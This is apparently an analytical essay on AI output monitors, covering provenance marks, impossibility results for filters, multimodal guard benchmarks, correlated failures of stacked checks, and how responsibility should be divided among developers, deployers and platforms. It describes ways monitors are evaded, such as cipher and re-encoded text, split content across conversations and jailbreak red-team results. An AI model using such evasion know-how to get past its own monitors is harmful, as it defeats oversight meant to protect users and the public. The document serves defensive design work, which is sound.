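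A mark is easier to forge when a personal computer adds it, because the computer's owner can alter the software that writes and signs the manifest. Phones are generally better protected, and the newest version of C2PA lets a certificate record how secure the signing device was. If later checks never skip an inspection because of a mark, forging an "approved" mark gains the fraudster nothing, though falsely marking a real photo as AI-generated could still damage the photographer's reputation.

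Privacy limits how much a mark should contain. A signature is useful because it identifies the signer, but that could endanger someone who films police violence. Microsoft has released a prototype that aims to let people verify a signature without learning who signed. Viewers may also start to distrust genuine recordings that have no credentials, which would hurt people without equipment that can add them.

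A mark that linked to a monitor's verdict would need to identify the particular answer or picture, for example with an ID number. The company could then update the verdict if it later found a problem, but each lookup might reveal who was viewing the content and when. Anthropic's text watermark avoids this because it contains nothing about the user, the organisation or the conversation. For the same reason, a phone that detected the watermark could not look up the monitor's verdict on that text.

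## What a monitor at the source can and cannot know

A signed mark could pass a monitor's verdict on to later checks, but the verdict would be limited by the information available to the monitor. The three main arguments against relying on a monitor at the source are that it has no information about how people will use the content, that the receiving end is a better place for the check, and that computer scientists have proved some checks can't be perfect. Each argument identifies a real limit, but none shows that the monitor is useless.

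### Judging content before anyone uses it

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay from 2024, that defences against misuse belong mainly outside AI models. Their reasoning also applies to an output monitor:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on what someone does with it later.
2. The monitor has the output but no information about its later use.
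3. The same output usually has both harmful and harmless uses.
4. Therefore the monitor can't tell whether the output will do harm.

Phishing is an example of misuse that a monitor at the source cannot recognize, because a phishing email is an ordinary email and the malicious part is a web page or attachment that the model never receives. To be sure of never writing a phishing email, a model would have to refuse to write any email. Similarly, someone can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context later.

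Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to the third premise, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. The premise holds for most subjects. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open safety classifier, notes that categories such as self-harm and cyber abuse include both harmful and legitimate requests. The classifier's rules therefore list both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism and victim support.

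The weak step is the last one, because a monitor needs only a probability. Let p be the probability that an output will do harm, L the cost of letting a harmful output through and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a fraudulent email does 50 times as much harm as wrongly blocking an honest one, the monitor should block any email with more than a 1/51 chance, or about 2%, of being fraudulent. For help with a biological weapon, the threshold would be far lower. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this reasoning for sexual images. A model can't determine whether the person in the picture consented, but many developers refuse all nudes, which is a much smaller loss to users than refusing all emails would be.

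The conversation can also greatly change the probability. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a classifier that reads the whole conversation, scores the user's intent and the content separately, and flags the conversation if either is harmful. Harmful conversations are rare (harassment made up 0.88% of live traffic), so the classifier needs good evidence.

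Suppose 1% of people who ask for a payroll notice are fraudsters, which is odds of 1 to 99. One user also asks how to stop staff from checking with the payroll office. If fraudsters are 50 times as likely as honest users to ask this, the odds that this user is a fraudster rise to 50 to 99, a probability of about 34%. The email filter that later receives the notice has no record of the question.

OpenAI's image tests showed some benefit from checking requests as well as pictures, and Cunningham and colleagues found something similar for text. Testers found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight target questions against the older system, after 27 hours on average, and one against the system that read requests and answers together, after 100 hours. The older system received three times as many queries, so the numbers of jailbreaks aren't directly comparable, and a single jailbreak is weak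 evidence of how long the newer system takes to break. The newer system also used a larger model to judge answers, so the extra context may not explain all of the improvement.

The best reply to this objection is that users control what they reveal. A careful fraudster asks for an ordinary notice and nothing else, which leaves the probability of fraud near 1%, and no threshold can separate that request from an honest one. Narayanan and Kapoor think a later review of the whole account is much easier, because investigators may have hundreds of requests to examine and perhaps a real attack to compare with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a response to their essay, agrees that many safety measures belong elsewhere but objects to ruling out the model altogether. A monitor at the source can likewise help in some cases by catching users who reveal their purpose, though its judgments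 about other users will be little better than guesses.

### Whether checks belong at the receiving end

If the source lacks information about later use, a natural response is to move the check to where the use happens. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, made the classic case for this approach in computer networks. Their argument, applied to harmful content, runs as follows:

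1. Some functions can work completely and correctly only with knowledge held at the ends of a communication.
2. Much of the knowledge needed to judge content is at the receiving end, such as whether the recipient expected it and what they are about to do with it.
3. Therefore the check belongs at the receiving end, and earlier checks can only be partial.

Only the first premise comes from Saltzer and colleagues, who were writing about problems such as copying a file between two computers. A network can check that it carried the data correctly, but errors can also occur in the disks and memory at either end. The receiving program should therefore read the finished copy back from disk and compare its checksum (a short number calculated from the data) with the original's.

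"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked data on every link between its gateways but not while the data sat inside one. A faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which corrupted source files for an operating system. Programmers had assumed that the network's checks protected the files, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts. As with the QR code on a personal phone, the existing checks worked properly but didn't cover the place where the damage happened.

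Saltzer and colleagues still see a use for partial checks. If a network loses one message in 100, a file sent as 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time, so a more reliable network avoids many retries. An output monitor can likewise leave fewer harmful messages for later filters to catch. The comparison is limited because a program can resend a damaged file, but a fraud victim may never recover the money.

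However, many recipients have no suitable check at their end. The employee scans the QR code with a personal phone, the mother takes the fake call on a basic phone, and the newsletter reader has only a sheet of paper.

Trust is also a problem. In *The end-to-end argument and application design*, Clark and Blumenthal point out that the original end-to-end paper, which Clark co-wrote, assumes two reliable ends that trust each other. Email users often don't trust the sender, and many leave spam and virus filtering to a mail server. The server can compare messages sent to many people and stop a virus before it reaches a vulnerable computer. Clark and Blumenthal therefore propose putting a function wherever the people who depend on it can trust that it will be done properly.

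Their version works well for deceived recipients, who would want a check and can leave it to an employer or mail provider. It works badly for willing recipients, because they and the sender both want the content to arrive. Saltzer and colleagues discuss a comparable case, in which a network encrypts all traffic to stop a misbehaving user from leaking information. They treat this as a separate requirement that encryption at the ends can't satisfy. The end-to-end argument is therefore a poor reason to leave checks to people who want the harmful content.

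A defender of the argument can reply that the source doesn't gain the missing knowledge just because the receiving end has no check. The mother's phone can't verify that her son made the call, but neither can the AI company. A check may still work at another end. Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers must identify the ends carefully, and that the ends can differ even between a live call and a recorded message. In the voice scam, the mother's phone is one end, but the fraud succeeds only when her bank sends the money. The bank can notice a payment to a new account and delay it without hearing the call.

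### What the proofs rule out

A monitor with all the relevant context would still face mathematical limits. The argument from these limits has three steps:

1. A useful monitor must pass harmless outputs as well as stop harmful ones.
2. For some kinds of harm, no program can do both for every possible output, or none can do it in a reasonable time.
3. Therefore no monitor can guarantee perfect results for those kinds of harm.

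The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which several results support under different assumptions. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered whether a check can judge outputs by their meaning. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, considered whether filters can work efficiently, and their results rely on time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that nobody can solve in less than a set amount of computing time.

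| Subject | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs (Glukhov and colleagues) | The output can be any program, of any length, and the rule concerns what the program does | No method gives the right answer for every program |
| Re-encoded text (Glukhov and colleagues) | The model can apply any reversible change to a text, the recipient may know how to reverse it, and the monitor reads only the output | The only consistent rules are to allow everything or block everything |
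| Split text (Glukhov and colleagues) | The user can get harmless pieces in separate conversations and knows how to combine them | Checking each output alone can't stop the user from assembling a harmful whole |
| Prompt filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist, and the filter is much faster than the model and must pass a varied set of innocent prompts | There is a model with harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from innocent ones |
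| Output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Time-lock puzzles exist, and neither the model nor the filter can consult the true standard of harm | For any model, there is another model and a standard of harm for which no efficient filter can distinguish the harmful outputs from the first model's outputs |

The result on programs is an application of Rice's theorem (1953). Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because real outputs have a maximum length. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that a perfect monitor exists in principle for any fixed maximum length. For some rules, however, no general method can construct that monitor for every length.

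The result on re-encoded text applies to outputs of limited length, but Glukhov and colleagues say that its strict form doesn't cover a check that also reads the user's input. A monitor at the source can read that input, but an email filter normally can't. The result therefore restricts downstream checks more than the AI company's own monitor.

A monitor that reads a whole conversation can still miss forbidden text that has been split up, since the pieces may come from different conversations. The danger depends on how much the model contributes. Anyone can get a chatbot to write the alphabet, but only someone who already knows the forbidden instructions could arrange the letters into them.

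The main result on prompts from Ball and colleagues concerns filters weaker than the model they guard. Their result on outputs also covers filters that run for longer than the model, which summaries of the work sometimes omit. Both results show that troublesome models exist, but neither shows that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct for the result on prompts may be contrived.

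They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, an attacker used a flaw that people had considered theoretical to steal over $60 million from programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The assumption about speed is also realistic. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) notes that filters have to decide quickly, while a model can spend much longer reasoning.

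A stronger objection is that impossible cases may be rare. Amer and colleagues stress that their results set no minimum on a monitor's average error. For any fixed pattern of use, some monitor would stop every forbidden output and almost never block a permitted one, although there may be no general way to find it.

Attackers, however, look for the cases that the monitor gets wrong instead of following a fixed pattern of use. Amer and colleagues calculate the minimum average loss per use by multiplying the share of uses by attackers, their success rate and the loss from each success. If one use in 10,000 is by an attacker, half the attacks succeed and each success costs $100,000, the average loss is at least $5 per use. Good results with everyone else don't reduce that minimum. The proofs are therefore a reason to distrust guarantees, but a company still needs tests with skilled attackers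 to learn how well its monitor works.

Amer and colleagues prove that if a monitor can observe every action a program takes and stop any of them, it can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions without having to predict the program's behavior from its text. Information-flow rules for AI agents are also enforced when the agent acts, but they depend on correct labels. If the harm lies in the text that an action delivers, the monitor has to judge that text, and the earlier limits apply again.

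A monitor at the source can also use information from inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that external filters miss this information, and Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to the model's workings can't be enough. Cunningham and colleagues added probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal calculations while it writes. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found an attack that made the system with probes answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. Access to the internal calculations is an advantage over later checks, which receive the output without them, but it isn't a guarantee.

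### Deceived recipients and ordinary tools

A deceived recipient opens content with ordinary tools, such as a camera app, a browser or a media player. The AI company can usually run the same kinds of tools first. It can decode a QR code, extract the words from a picture, transcribe a recording and render markup as a browser would, then check the results. Many such tools exist, but a company can keep an up-to-date list of the common ones.

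This approach avoids the problem of re-encoded text, where the recipient may know how to reverse a change that the monitor can't. The employee has no prior arrangement with the fraudster and uses whatever the phone provides.

Fraudsters occasionally persuade someone to do something unusual, such as pasting a command into Terminal. The victim then needs instructions, and if an AI system writes them, its monitor can read them.

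A monitor may still miss a problem even if it uses the same tools as the recipient. The QR code on the concert poster led to a genuine page when the monitor checked it. Email programs may also display the same message differently, so a company would have to test several.

### Willing recipients and agreed disguises

A willing recipient can use any reversible disguise for a text, whether they agree on it with someone else or choose it alone. If a monitor could decode 50 formats, there would still be 2,500 ways to apply two of them in sequence and 125,000 ways to apply three. Adding decoders makes disguises less convenient, but it can't cover every possible disguise.

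The monitor still has an advantage over later checks, such as an email filter that receives only the disguised version. If the AI system applies the disguise, the user must have told it how, so the conversation contains some form of the instruction. If the user applies the disguise afterwards, the monitor has already read the plain text.

Users can also disguise the instruction, and the result on prompt filters shows that no fast filter can catch every attempt. But disguising it takes skill and may make the model's answers much worse, as Cunningham and colleagues found with difficult science questions.

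A company could instead block everything its monitor can't read. This would stop many disguises, including new ones, but it would also block encrypted files, compressed data and perhaps text in rare languages. It wouldn't stop a disguise that looks like ordinary prose.

Rescorla (2026) concludes that preventing misuse by sophisticated users isn't practical. Glukhov and colleagues recommend methods from computer security, including access controls and monitoring of users. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) also favours access controls, because the same answer can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why. These controls would let a company reserve specialised answers for people with a legitimate need, though it would have to find out who its users are.

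Later checks can help too if they control something that the recipient can't get by decoding a message, as DNA suppliers do.

### Large letters on a photo frame

Suppose a man asks an AI system to turn a page of instructions for his mother's heating controls into pictures with very large letters. She has poor eyesight, and her digital photo frame displays only pictures. Many text filters can't read text in pictures, so a person trying to avoid those filters would also want this conversion.

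A monitor that treated the change of form as a sign of bad intent would nearly always be wrong. If 100 of every million such requests came from people trying to avoid a filter, blocking them all would stop those 100 and 999,900 legitimate ones. The man's explanation that his mother has poor eyesight shouldn't count for much either, since anyone could give it and asking for proof would be intrusive.

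The system has the text before it draws the pictures, so the monitor can judge that text as it would in a chat window, without knowing why the man wants pictures. Whether the output is text or pictures, the monitor should allow heating instructions and block instructions for a weapon. It should also check the finished pictures, because the image generator might get a temperature wrong and the man's mother would have no reason to doubt it.

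The system could attach the words to each picture as alt text, a written description that screen readers speak aloud. This would help blind users and allow later text filters to check the words. Someone trying to avoid those filters could remove the alt text, but most honest users would have no reason to.

The change of form matters more when the monitor has been relying on a later check. It might pass the payroll notice as text partly because the employer's mail filter will examine it, but a filter that reads only text can't examine a picture of the notice. The notice is then more likely to reach the employee, even though the change of form doesn't make the user more likely to be a fraudster. Turning the heating instructions into pictures takes no protection away from the man's mother, because no later filter was going to check them.

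## How a monitor should take later channels into account

An output monitor can leave some of its work to a later check only if that check is present and can read the content in its next form. Developers can often find this out in advance. They can then estimate how much the later checks will miss and make the monitor stricter where little else would stop the harm.

### A procedure in seven steps

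Suppose a housing association uses an AI system to write notices for its tenants. After a gas leak, the system writes, "You can switch your boiler back on once an engineer has checked it." The association emails the notice, plays it as a recorded phone message and prints it on a poster for the lobby. The poster template has room for only one line, so the poster reads, "You can switch your boiler back on."

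A monitor that checks only the text will correctly pass the notice, and a tenant who follows the poster may still get hurt. The developer and the association could prevent this with seven steps:

1. List where the output is likely to go and what form it will have there.
2. Convert the output to that form with the tools the recipient will use.
3. Judge the converted output together with the conversation that produced it.
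4. Follow a fixed rule for anything the monitor can't read.
5. Limit what the output can trigger without a person's approval.
6. Tell later checks what the monitor has inspected.
7. Review incidents and correct the list.

The list of later channels can be short, because most applications send their output to only a few places. The housing association's list has three entries: an email, a phone message and a poster. In a general chat window, the developer has to guess from clues in the request. Someone who asks for a poster will probably print it, and people will probably scan a QR code with a phone. If there are no clues, the monitor shouldn't rely on any later check.

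The destination can also affect how strict the monitor should be. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which covers a video generator and its social app, describes stricter thresholds for videos in the app's feed. This makes sense because a bad video in a feed reaches many people who didn't ask for it.

For the second step, OpenAI checks Sora 2's video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene. For the boiler notice, someone has to fill in the template and check the finished poster. The AI company doesn't have the template, so the association must supply it or run the check itself.

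A monitor can judge converted output much more easily if it also has the original text. With only the poster, it would need the background information that a boiler can be dangerous after a leak. A simple program with no information about boilers could compare the poster with the notice and report that half the sentence was missing.

Limits on what an output can trigger are useful because they don't depend on recognising harm. The association could require a staff member to approve any message to all tenants and allow QR codes only if they lead to its own website. Information-flow labels set similar limits for AI agents.

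The message passed to later checks should be specific. "Text checked, link checked on 4 May, finished poster not checked" is more useful than "safe" because the print office can see what still needs checking. A provenance mark could carry this message, but it shouldn't replace any part of a later check.

After an incident, the association should find out whether the check was absent, couldn't read the poster, ran before the text changed or made a mistake. People complain only about failures they notice, so the association should also send harmless test items along each route. It could email 100 QR codes that lead to a test page and count how many the mail filter decodes. If the filter decodes all 100, its failure rate on similar codes is probably below 3%.

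### One guard model for every form

A company can check outputs with a single guard model that accepts text, pictures, sound and video, rather than converting each output to text first. Such a model can take tone and layout into account.

Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *OmniGuard*, trained such a guard on over 210,000 examples. It gives a verdict, names the kind of harm and writes a short explanation. The larger version had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 77.2 out of 100 on text and about 75 on pictures. On sound, it scored 87.8 when a speech synthesiser read out prompts from a text test, but only 43.7 on MuTox, a test of toxic speech. Prompts read aloud mostly test whether a guard understands the words, so the 87.8 is weak evidence of how well it detects harm in the way people speak.

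The researchers also trained versions of the guard without one form, such as video, and then tested them on that form. The average F1 score was 79.4 on forms left out of training and 81.8 on forms included in it. This suggests that much of what a guard learns from one form carries over to another.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, trained a similar guard on 181,000 examples. The larger version had an average F1 score of 86.39 on 24 tests of users' requests, but 72.85 on eight tests of AI responses. An output monitor has to judge responses, so the lower score is the relevant one. Six datasets test both:

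| Dataset | Requests (F1) | Responses (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL | 99.63 | 70.58 |
| HarmBench | 100.00 | 85.08 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.51 | 75.52 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.50 | 85.89 |
| Nemotron | 80.30 | 80.05 |
| AdvBench | 100.00 | 99.81 |

The response score is lower on all six, although three of the differences are tiny. SPA-VL strongly affects the average because it supplies two-thirds of the response examples. The larger gaps may arise because a request often states its aim openly, while a response may contain one harmful detail in a long, mostly harmless answer.

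All the responses in these tests are text, even where the request includes a picture or a recording. The scores therefore don't measure how well the guard would judge a generated picture, voice or video.

Some evidence suggests that generated video is hard to judge. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), Jiang, Miao and colleagues had three general AI models assess 32,592 generated videos with sound. The models all agreed on only 62% and sometimes missed harm that came from the picture and sound together. Three human experts all agreed on 96%, so the researchers used the experts' labels instead.

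Jiang and colleagues also trained a newer guard, PerceptGuard, which has a similar gap between its scores on requests (88.98) and responses (74.83). In another test, they added harmless material in other forms to a harmful item. As they added more, the recall of the smaller GuardReasoner-Omni model fell from 73% to 56%. A monitor should therefore check the parts of an output separately as well as together. Checking them only separately would miss the harm in the painkiller chart, which comes from the combination.

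OpenAI reports better results for its own safeguards on finished Sora 2 videos. In a test based on thousands of adversarial prompts, the safeguards caught between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe content, depending on the category, and passed between 94.6% and 99.1% of harmless content. OpenAI chose and graded the test itself, but it measured both missed unsafe content and wrongly blocked harmless content, using videos in the form that users receive.

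### An outside test of the guards

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both guards and general AI models on requests from 37 sources. The table shows the percentage that each of three models handled correctly. OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni are the larger versions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a general model from 2025.

| Test | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
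|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful text in cipher | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Safe text and safe picture, harmful together | 8 | 73 | 71 |
| Harmful video from an unfamiliar source | 26 | 8 | 31 |
| Harmless spoken queries | 98 | 63 | 97 |
| Harmless video queries | 95 | 53 | 86 |
| Harmless pictures with suspicious-sounding instructions | 97 | 26 | 63 |

GuardReasoner-Omni looks far better than OmniGuard at detecting harmful combinations of text and pictures. But it wrongly flagged 74% of harmless pictures when the accompanying instruction resembled one from a known attack, so some of its success may come from flagging picture requests too readily.

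Neither guard is good enough to use alone for every form of output. A company could use one of them as an extra check on pictures, but it should first measure the guard's false positives on its own traffic, and it should keep its text classifier. The general models of late 2026 are much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a small specialised guard may not be the best choice where a company can afford a larger model.

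### Content the monitor can't read

Both guards missed all the text in cipher, presumably because they couldn't read it. A monitor needs a separate result for unreadable text so that it doesn't treat that text as harmless. Gemini scored 100%, but that test contained only harmful text, so a model that blocked every cipher, including a child's puzzle, would get the same score.

A monitor can often avoid the problem if the AI system writes plain text and an ordinary program converts it after the check. Suppose a blind student asks for lecture notes as a Braille file. The model writes the notes, the monitor reads them, and a standard program then turns the letters into Braille characters, so the monitor never has to read Braille. The same arrangement works for compressed files, QR codes and some speech, though the monitor can't catch mistakes in the conversion.

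If the content arrives in an unfamiliar form, the monitor should try the common public decoders. It also needs a limit on how many layers it will unpack, so that nobody can keep it busy forever. If it still can't read the content, the right response depends on what the AI system contributed:

- If a user uploads an encrypted backup and asks the system to rename it, the system can return the file unchanged. It has added nothing harmful.
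- If the model itself wrote something in a code that the monitor can't decode, the company should hold it back and have the model write plain text for an ordinary program to encode.
- If the monitor is weak in a particular language, it should use a translator or a stronger model. Blocking the language would exclude everyone who speaks it.

Stricter rules are reasonable where the possible harm is extreme. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the classifiers Anthropic uses against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons learn to block certain ciphers. A company can accept blocking some harmless cipher puzzles for that purpose, but it would be hard to defend the same rule in conversations about low-risk topics such as cooking.

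### How much several checks miss together

Let a be the probability that a check applies, and let r be its recall when it does. The check then stops a share a × r of harmful items, which is its effective recall. If there are n checks and they miss items independently, the share that gets past all of them is:

missed = (1 − a₁r₁) × (1 − a₂r₂) × … × (1 − aₙrₙ)

Suppose an AI outputs a malicious link. If the link is text, it goes to a work computer, where all three checks apply, but if it is a QR code, it goes to an employee's phone.

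| Check | Recall when it applies | Applies to QR code | Effective recall for QR code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | 0.9 | Never | 0 |
| Browser's list of malicious sites | 0.9 | On half of phones | 0.45 |
| Company's web proxy | 0.8 | On five phones in eight | 0.5 |

- **Text link:** 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, so the checks miss 0.2%.
- **QR code:** 1 × 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275, so the checks miss 27.5%.

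The share missed is nearly 140 times higher for the QR code. Adding a decoder to the mail filter would reduce this share more than improving the browser's list. The decoder would raise the filter's effective recall to 0.9 and reduce the QR figure to 2.75%, while raising the list's recall from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce it only to about 25%.

The formula assumes that having one check doesn't make a phone more likely to have another, which is doubtful. Suppose every phone with the browser's list also uses the proxy. Then half of the phones have both checks, an eighth have only the proxy and three-eighths have neither:

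(1/2 × 0.1 × 0.2) + (1/8 × 0.2) + (3/8 × 1) = 0.41

The checks now miss 41% instead of 27.5%, because the protection is concentrated on the same phones. A company that manages only some of its employees' phones will have roughly this pattern.

### When checks make the same mistakes

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the simpler version of the formula, which multiplies the miss rates, and notes that it needs correcting where checks don't fail independently. The correction can be very large. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), one safeguard fails 1% of the time, but several independent ones fail together only once in 10 billion. It takes only five safeguards to reach that figure, and few engineers would believe it for a real system.

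Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database, miss the same action. The test included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both judges would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time.

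Combining an AI judge with a different kind of check worked much better. A set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text of each action missed 13.4% on its own. Together, the rules and one judge missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

In the text link example, suppose the browser's list misses half of what the mail filter misses, perhaps because both use similar lists of known sites. The three checks together then miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 1%, which is five times the original figure.

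Some of the overlap may arise because certain cases are hard for any check. Yang estimated that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the overlap between judges, depending on the method, and concluded that the data couldn't settle the question. Shared origins are another likely cause. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different sources can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods. OmniGuard, GuardReasoner-Omni and PerceptGuard all started from the same family of general models, Qwen2.5-Omni, so a company that used all three might gain less than it expected.

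Buying models from different companies helps only partly. On one set of tests in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, and more accurate models had more errors in common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining different models improved reliability by less than half as much as would be expected if their errors were independent.

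A company should judge a new check by how many harmful items it catches that the existing checks miss. Yang added rules that reduced the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But in stacks that already had three AI judges, the improved rules caught nothing that the original rules hadn't caught.

Fixed rules did well in the study, but nobody was trying to get around them, and they missed 52.9% of cases from an unfamiliar field. An attacker who knows a fixed rule can often avoid it. It is probably safer to pair a monitor with checks that use different evidence, such as a bank's checks on payments, than with another program that reads the same text.

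### What blocking costs

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI company checks a million QR codes and 0.1% of them are malicious. The monitor has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless codes:

- Malicious codes caught: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- Harmless codes flagged: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

Only about one flag in 12 is correct, so blocking every flagged code is worthwhile if a malicious code does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That may well be true if the code leads to a page that steals bank details. But blocking them all would still leave nearly 10,000 people without the poster, ticket or menu they asked for, and some of them would go to a service with no monitor.

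The share of a monitor's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the harm is. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* reports a 0.88% rate for harassment. At that rate, a monitor that catches 90% of harassment and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would make 7,920 correct flags and 9,912 wrong ones per million, so about 44% of its flags would be correct.

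A second, more careful check can remove many false alarms. If it again flagged 95% of the malicious codes but only 2% of the harmless ones, the company would block 855 malicious codes and about 200 harmless ones. These figures are also optimistic if the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues used this arrangement for text. A classifier that needed little compute checked all traffic and sent about 10% of it to one that needed more. Together with other improvements, this reduced total compute to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier had needed.

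The company can also respond differently to different flags. *HaloGuard 1.0* suggests blocking a request automatically when the classifier is confident, and sending less certain cases to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. For a doubtful QR code, the company could make the poster but print the web address beside the code, or ask the user to confirm the address. These steps inconvenience an honest user very little, so the company can use them on weaker evidence.

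### Delay, privacy and accessibility

The procedure adds work, some of it while a user is waiting. GuardReasoner-Omni writes 177 tokens on average, which would take about 1.8 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that OmniGuard's written reasoning also adds delay. In their tests, training on explanations raised OmniGuard's average F1 score by only one to two points over training on labels alone. PerceptGuard is trained on written reasons but can give its verdict without writing any, which is probably the better design for a monitor that has to be quick.

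Checking output while the system continues to work also reduces delay. In *SentGuard*'s simulations, an average answer needed 16 checks of 36 milliseconds each. Stopping the model for each check added 576 milliseconds in total, but letting it keep writing during the checks usually added only 36. *SentGuard* works only on text, and continuous sound is harder to divide into pieces that a monitor can judge.

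The acceptable delay depends on the channel. Three extra seconds hardly matter for a printed poster but would disrupt a phone call. A company can use slow, careful checks for printed notices and emails, and fast checks for live speech. It shouldn't drop the slow checks everywhere because they are too slow for one channel.

Privacy is a more serious objection. A complete record of where every output went would help with incident reviews, but it would also reveal a lot about people's private and working lives. The AI company can usually manage with much less. If a housing association uses the AI to write a notice, the company needs to know that the notice will become a poster, but not which building it is for. The association can check the finished poster on its own computers and, if something goes wrong, report the wording without the tenants' names.

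Without detailed records, some patterns are harder to find, such as one fraudster using many accounts. That loss seems acceptable for most content. A company has a stronger case for keeping detailed records where the possible harm is severe, or where it already has evidence that an account is misusing the service.

The procedure could also make AI less useful to disabled people, who often need content in another form. In Wang and colleagues' tests, GuardReasoner-Omni correctly passed 99% of one set of harmless text questions but only 63% of harmless spoken queries. The comparison is rough because the two sets contained different questions, but a service with similar error rates would interrupt people who have to speak far more often than people who type.

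An overall false-positive rate can hide this, because most users type. Suppose 95% of harmless requests are text and 5% are speech. With the error rates above, the monitor would wrongly flag only 2.8% of harmless requests overall, even though it would flag 37% of the spoken ones. Companies should therefore measure false positives separately for each form, and lower any high rate before they use the monitor to block anything in that form.

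### Who is responsible for each hop

Four kinds of organisation can check content after someone asks for it: the developer of the AI system, the deployer that uses the system in its own service, the platform that carries the content, and the maker of the device that displays or executes it. Each has information or powers that the others lack.

| Party | What it knows | What it can do | Main weakness |
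|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The request, and the output as it leaves the system | Fix a fault for all its customers at once | Rarely knows the final use |
| Deployer | The likely recipients, templates and tools | Test the finished form and limit what it triggers | May lack time or expertise |
| Platform | How content spreads, and users' complaints | Check again later and remove copies | Normally lacks the conversation |
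| Device maker | The action the user is about to take | Warn or refuse at the last moment | Can't easily change old devices, and may intrude on private content |

There are few developers, and they have money and experts, which is a reason to make them responsible for everything. But a developer that had to answer for every distant harm would have a strong reason to block anything doubtful, and its users would suffer most from that. It also couldn't have prevented the boiler poster, because it never had the template that cut the sentence in half.

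Leaving everything to the deployer is also a problem, because a deployer such as a housing association may not know that a safety service ignores sound or that a filter can't decode QR codes. The developer knows the first of these, or can easily find out. At a minimum, it should tell deployers which forms its monitor covers, with the recall and false-positive rate for each. Without these figures, a deployer can't use the formula for combined checks and has to guess.

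A fair general rule is that whoever changes the content's form should make sure the new form is suitably checked. The association turned the notice into a poster, so it should have checked the poster. If the AI company had supplied the template as part of a poster-making feature, the company should have checked it instead. A platform that turns posts into spoken summaries would be responsible for checking the summaries, even though somebody else wrote the posts.

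The worst content needs an exception to this rule. OpenAI scans for child sexual abuse material in its own apps and also when other companies use its models, unless a customer meets strict criteria for removing the scan. A developer shouldn't rely on every deployer being careful enough to prevent a harm this serious. People also disagree much less about what this scan should block than they do about, say, political satire.

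Small deployers also need different treatment. A village club that makes one poster a year won't carry out a seven-step procedure and shouldn't be expected to. The company that sells the poster software can run the checks for thousands of clubs. A large employer or a bank can reasonably run more of the checks itself.

When responsibility is divided, each party may assume that another is checking. The deployer can reduce this risk by naming an owner for each hop on its list. It should set *a* to zero for any hop where nobody has confirmed that a check exists and can read the content. For the boiler notice, the caretaker who puts up the poster could own the last hop and compare the poster with a copy of the original notice.
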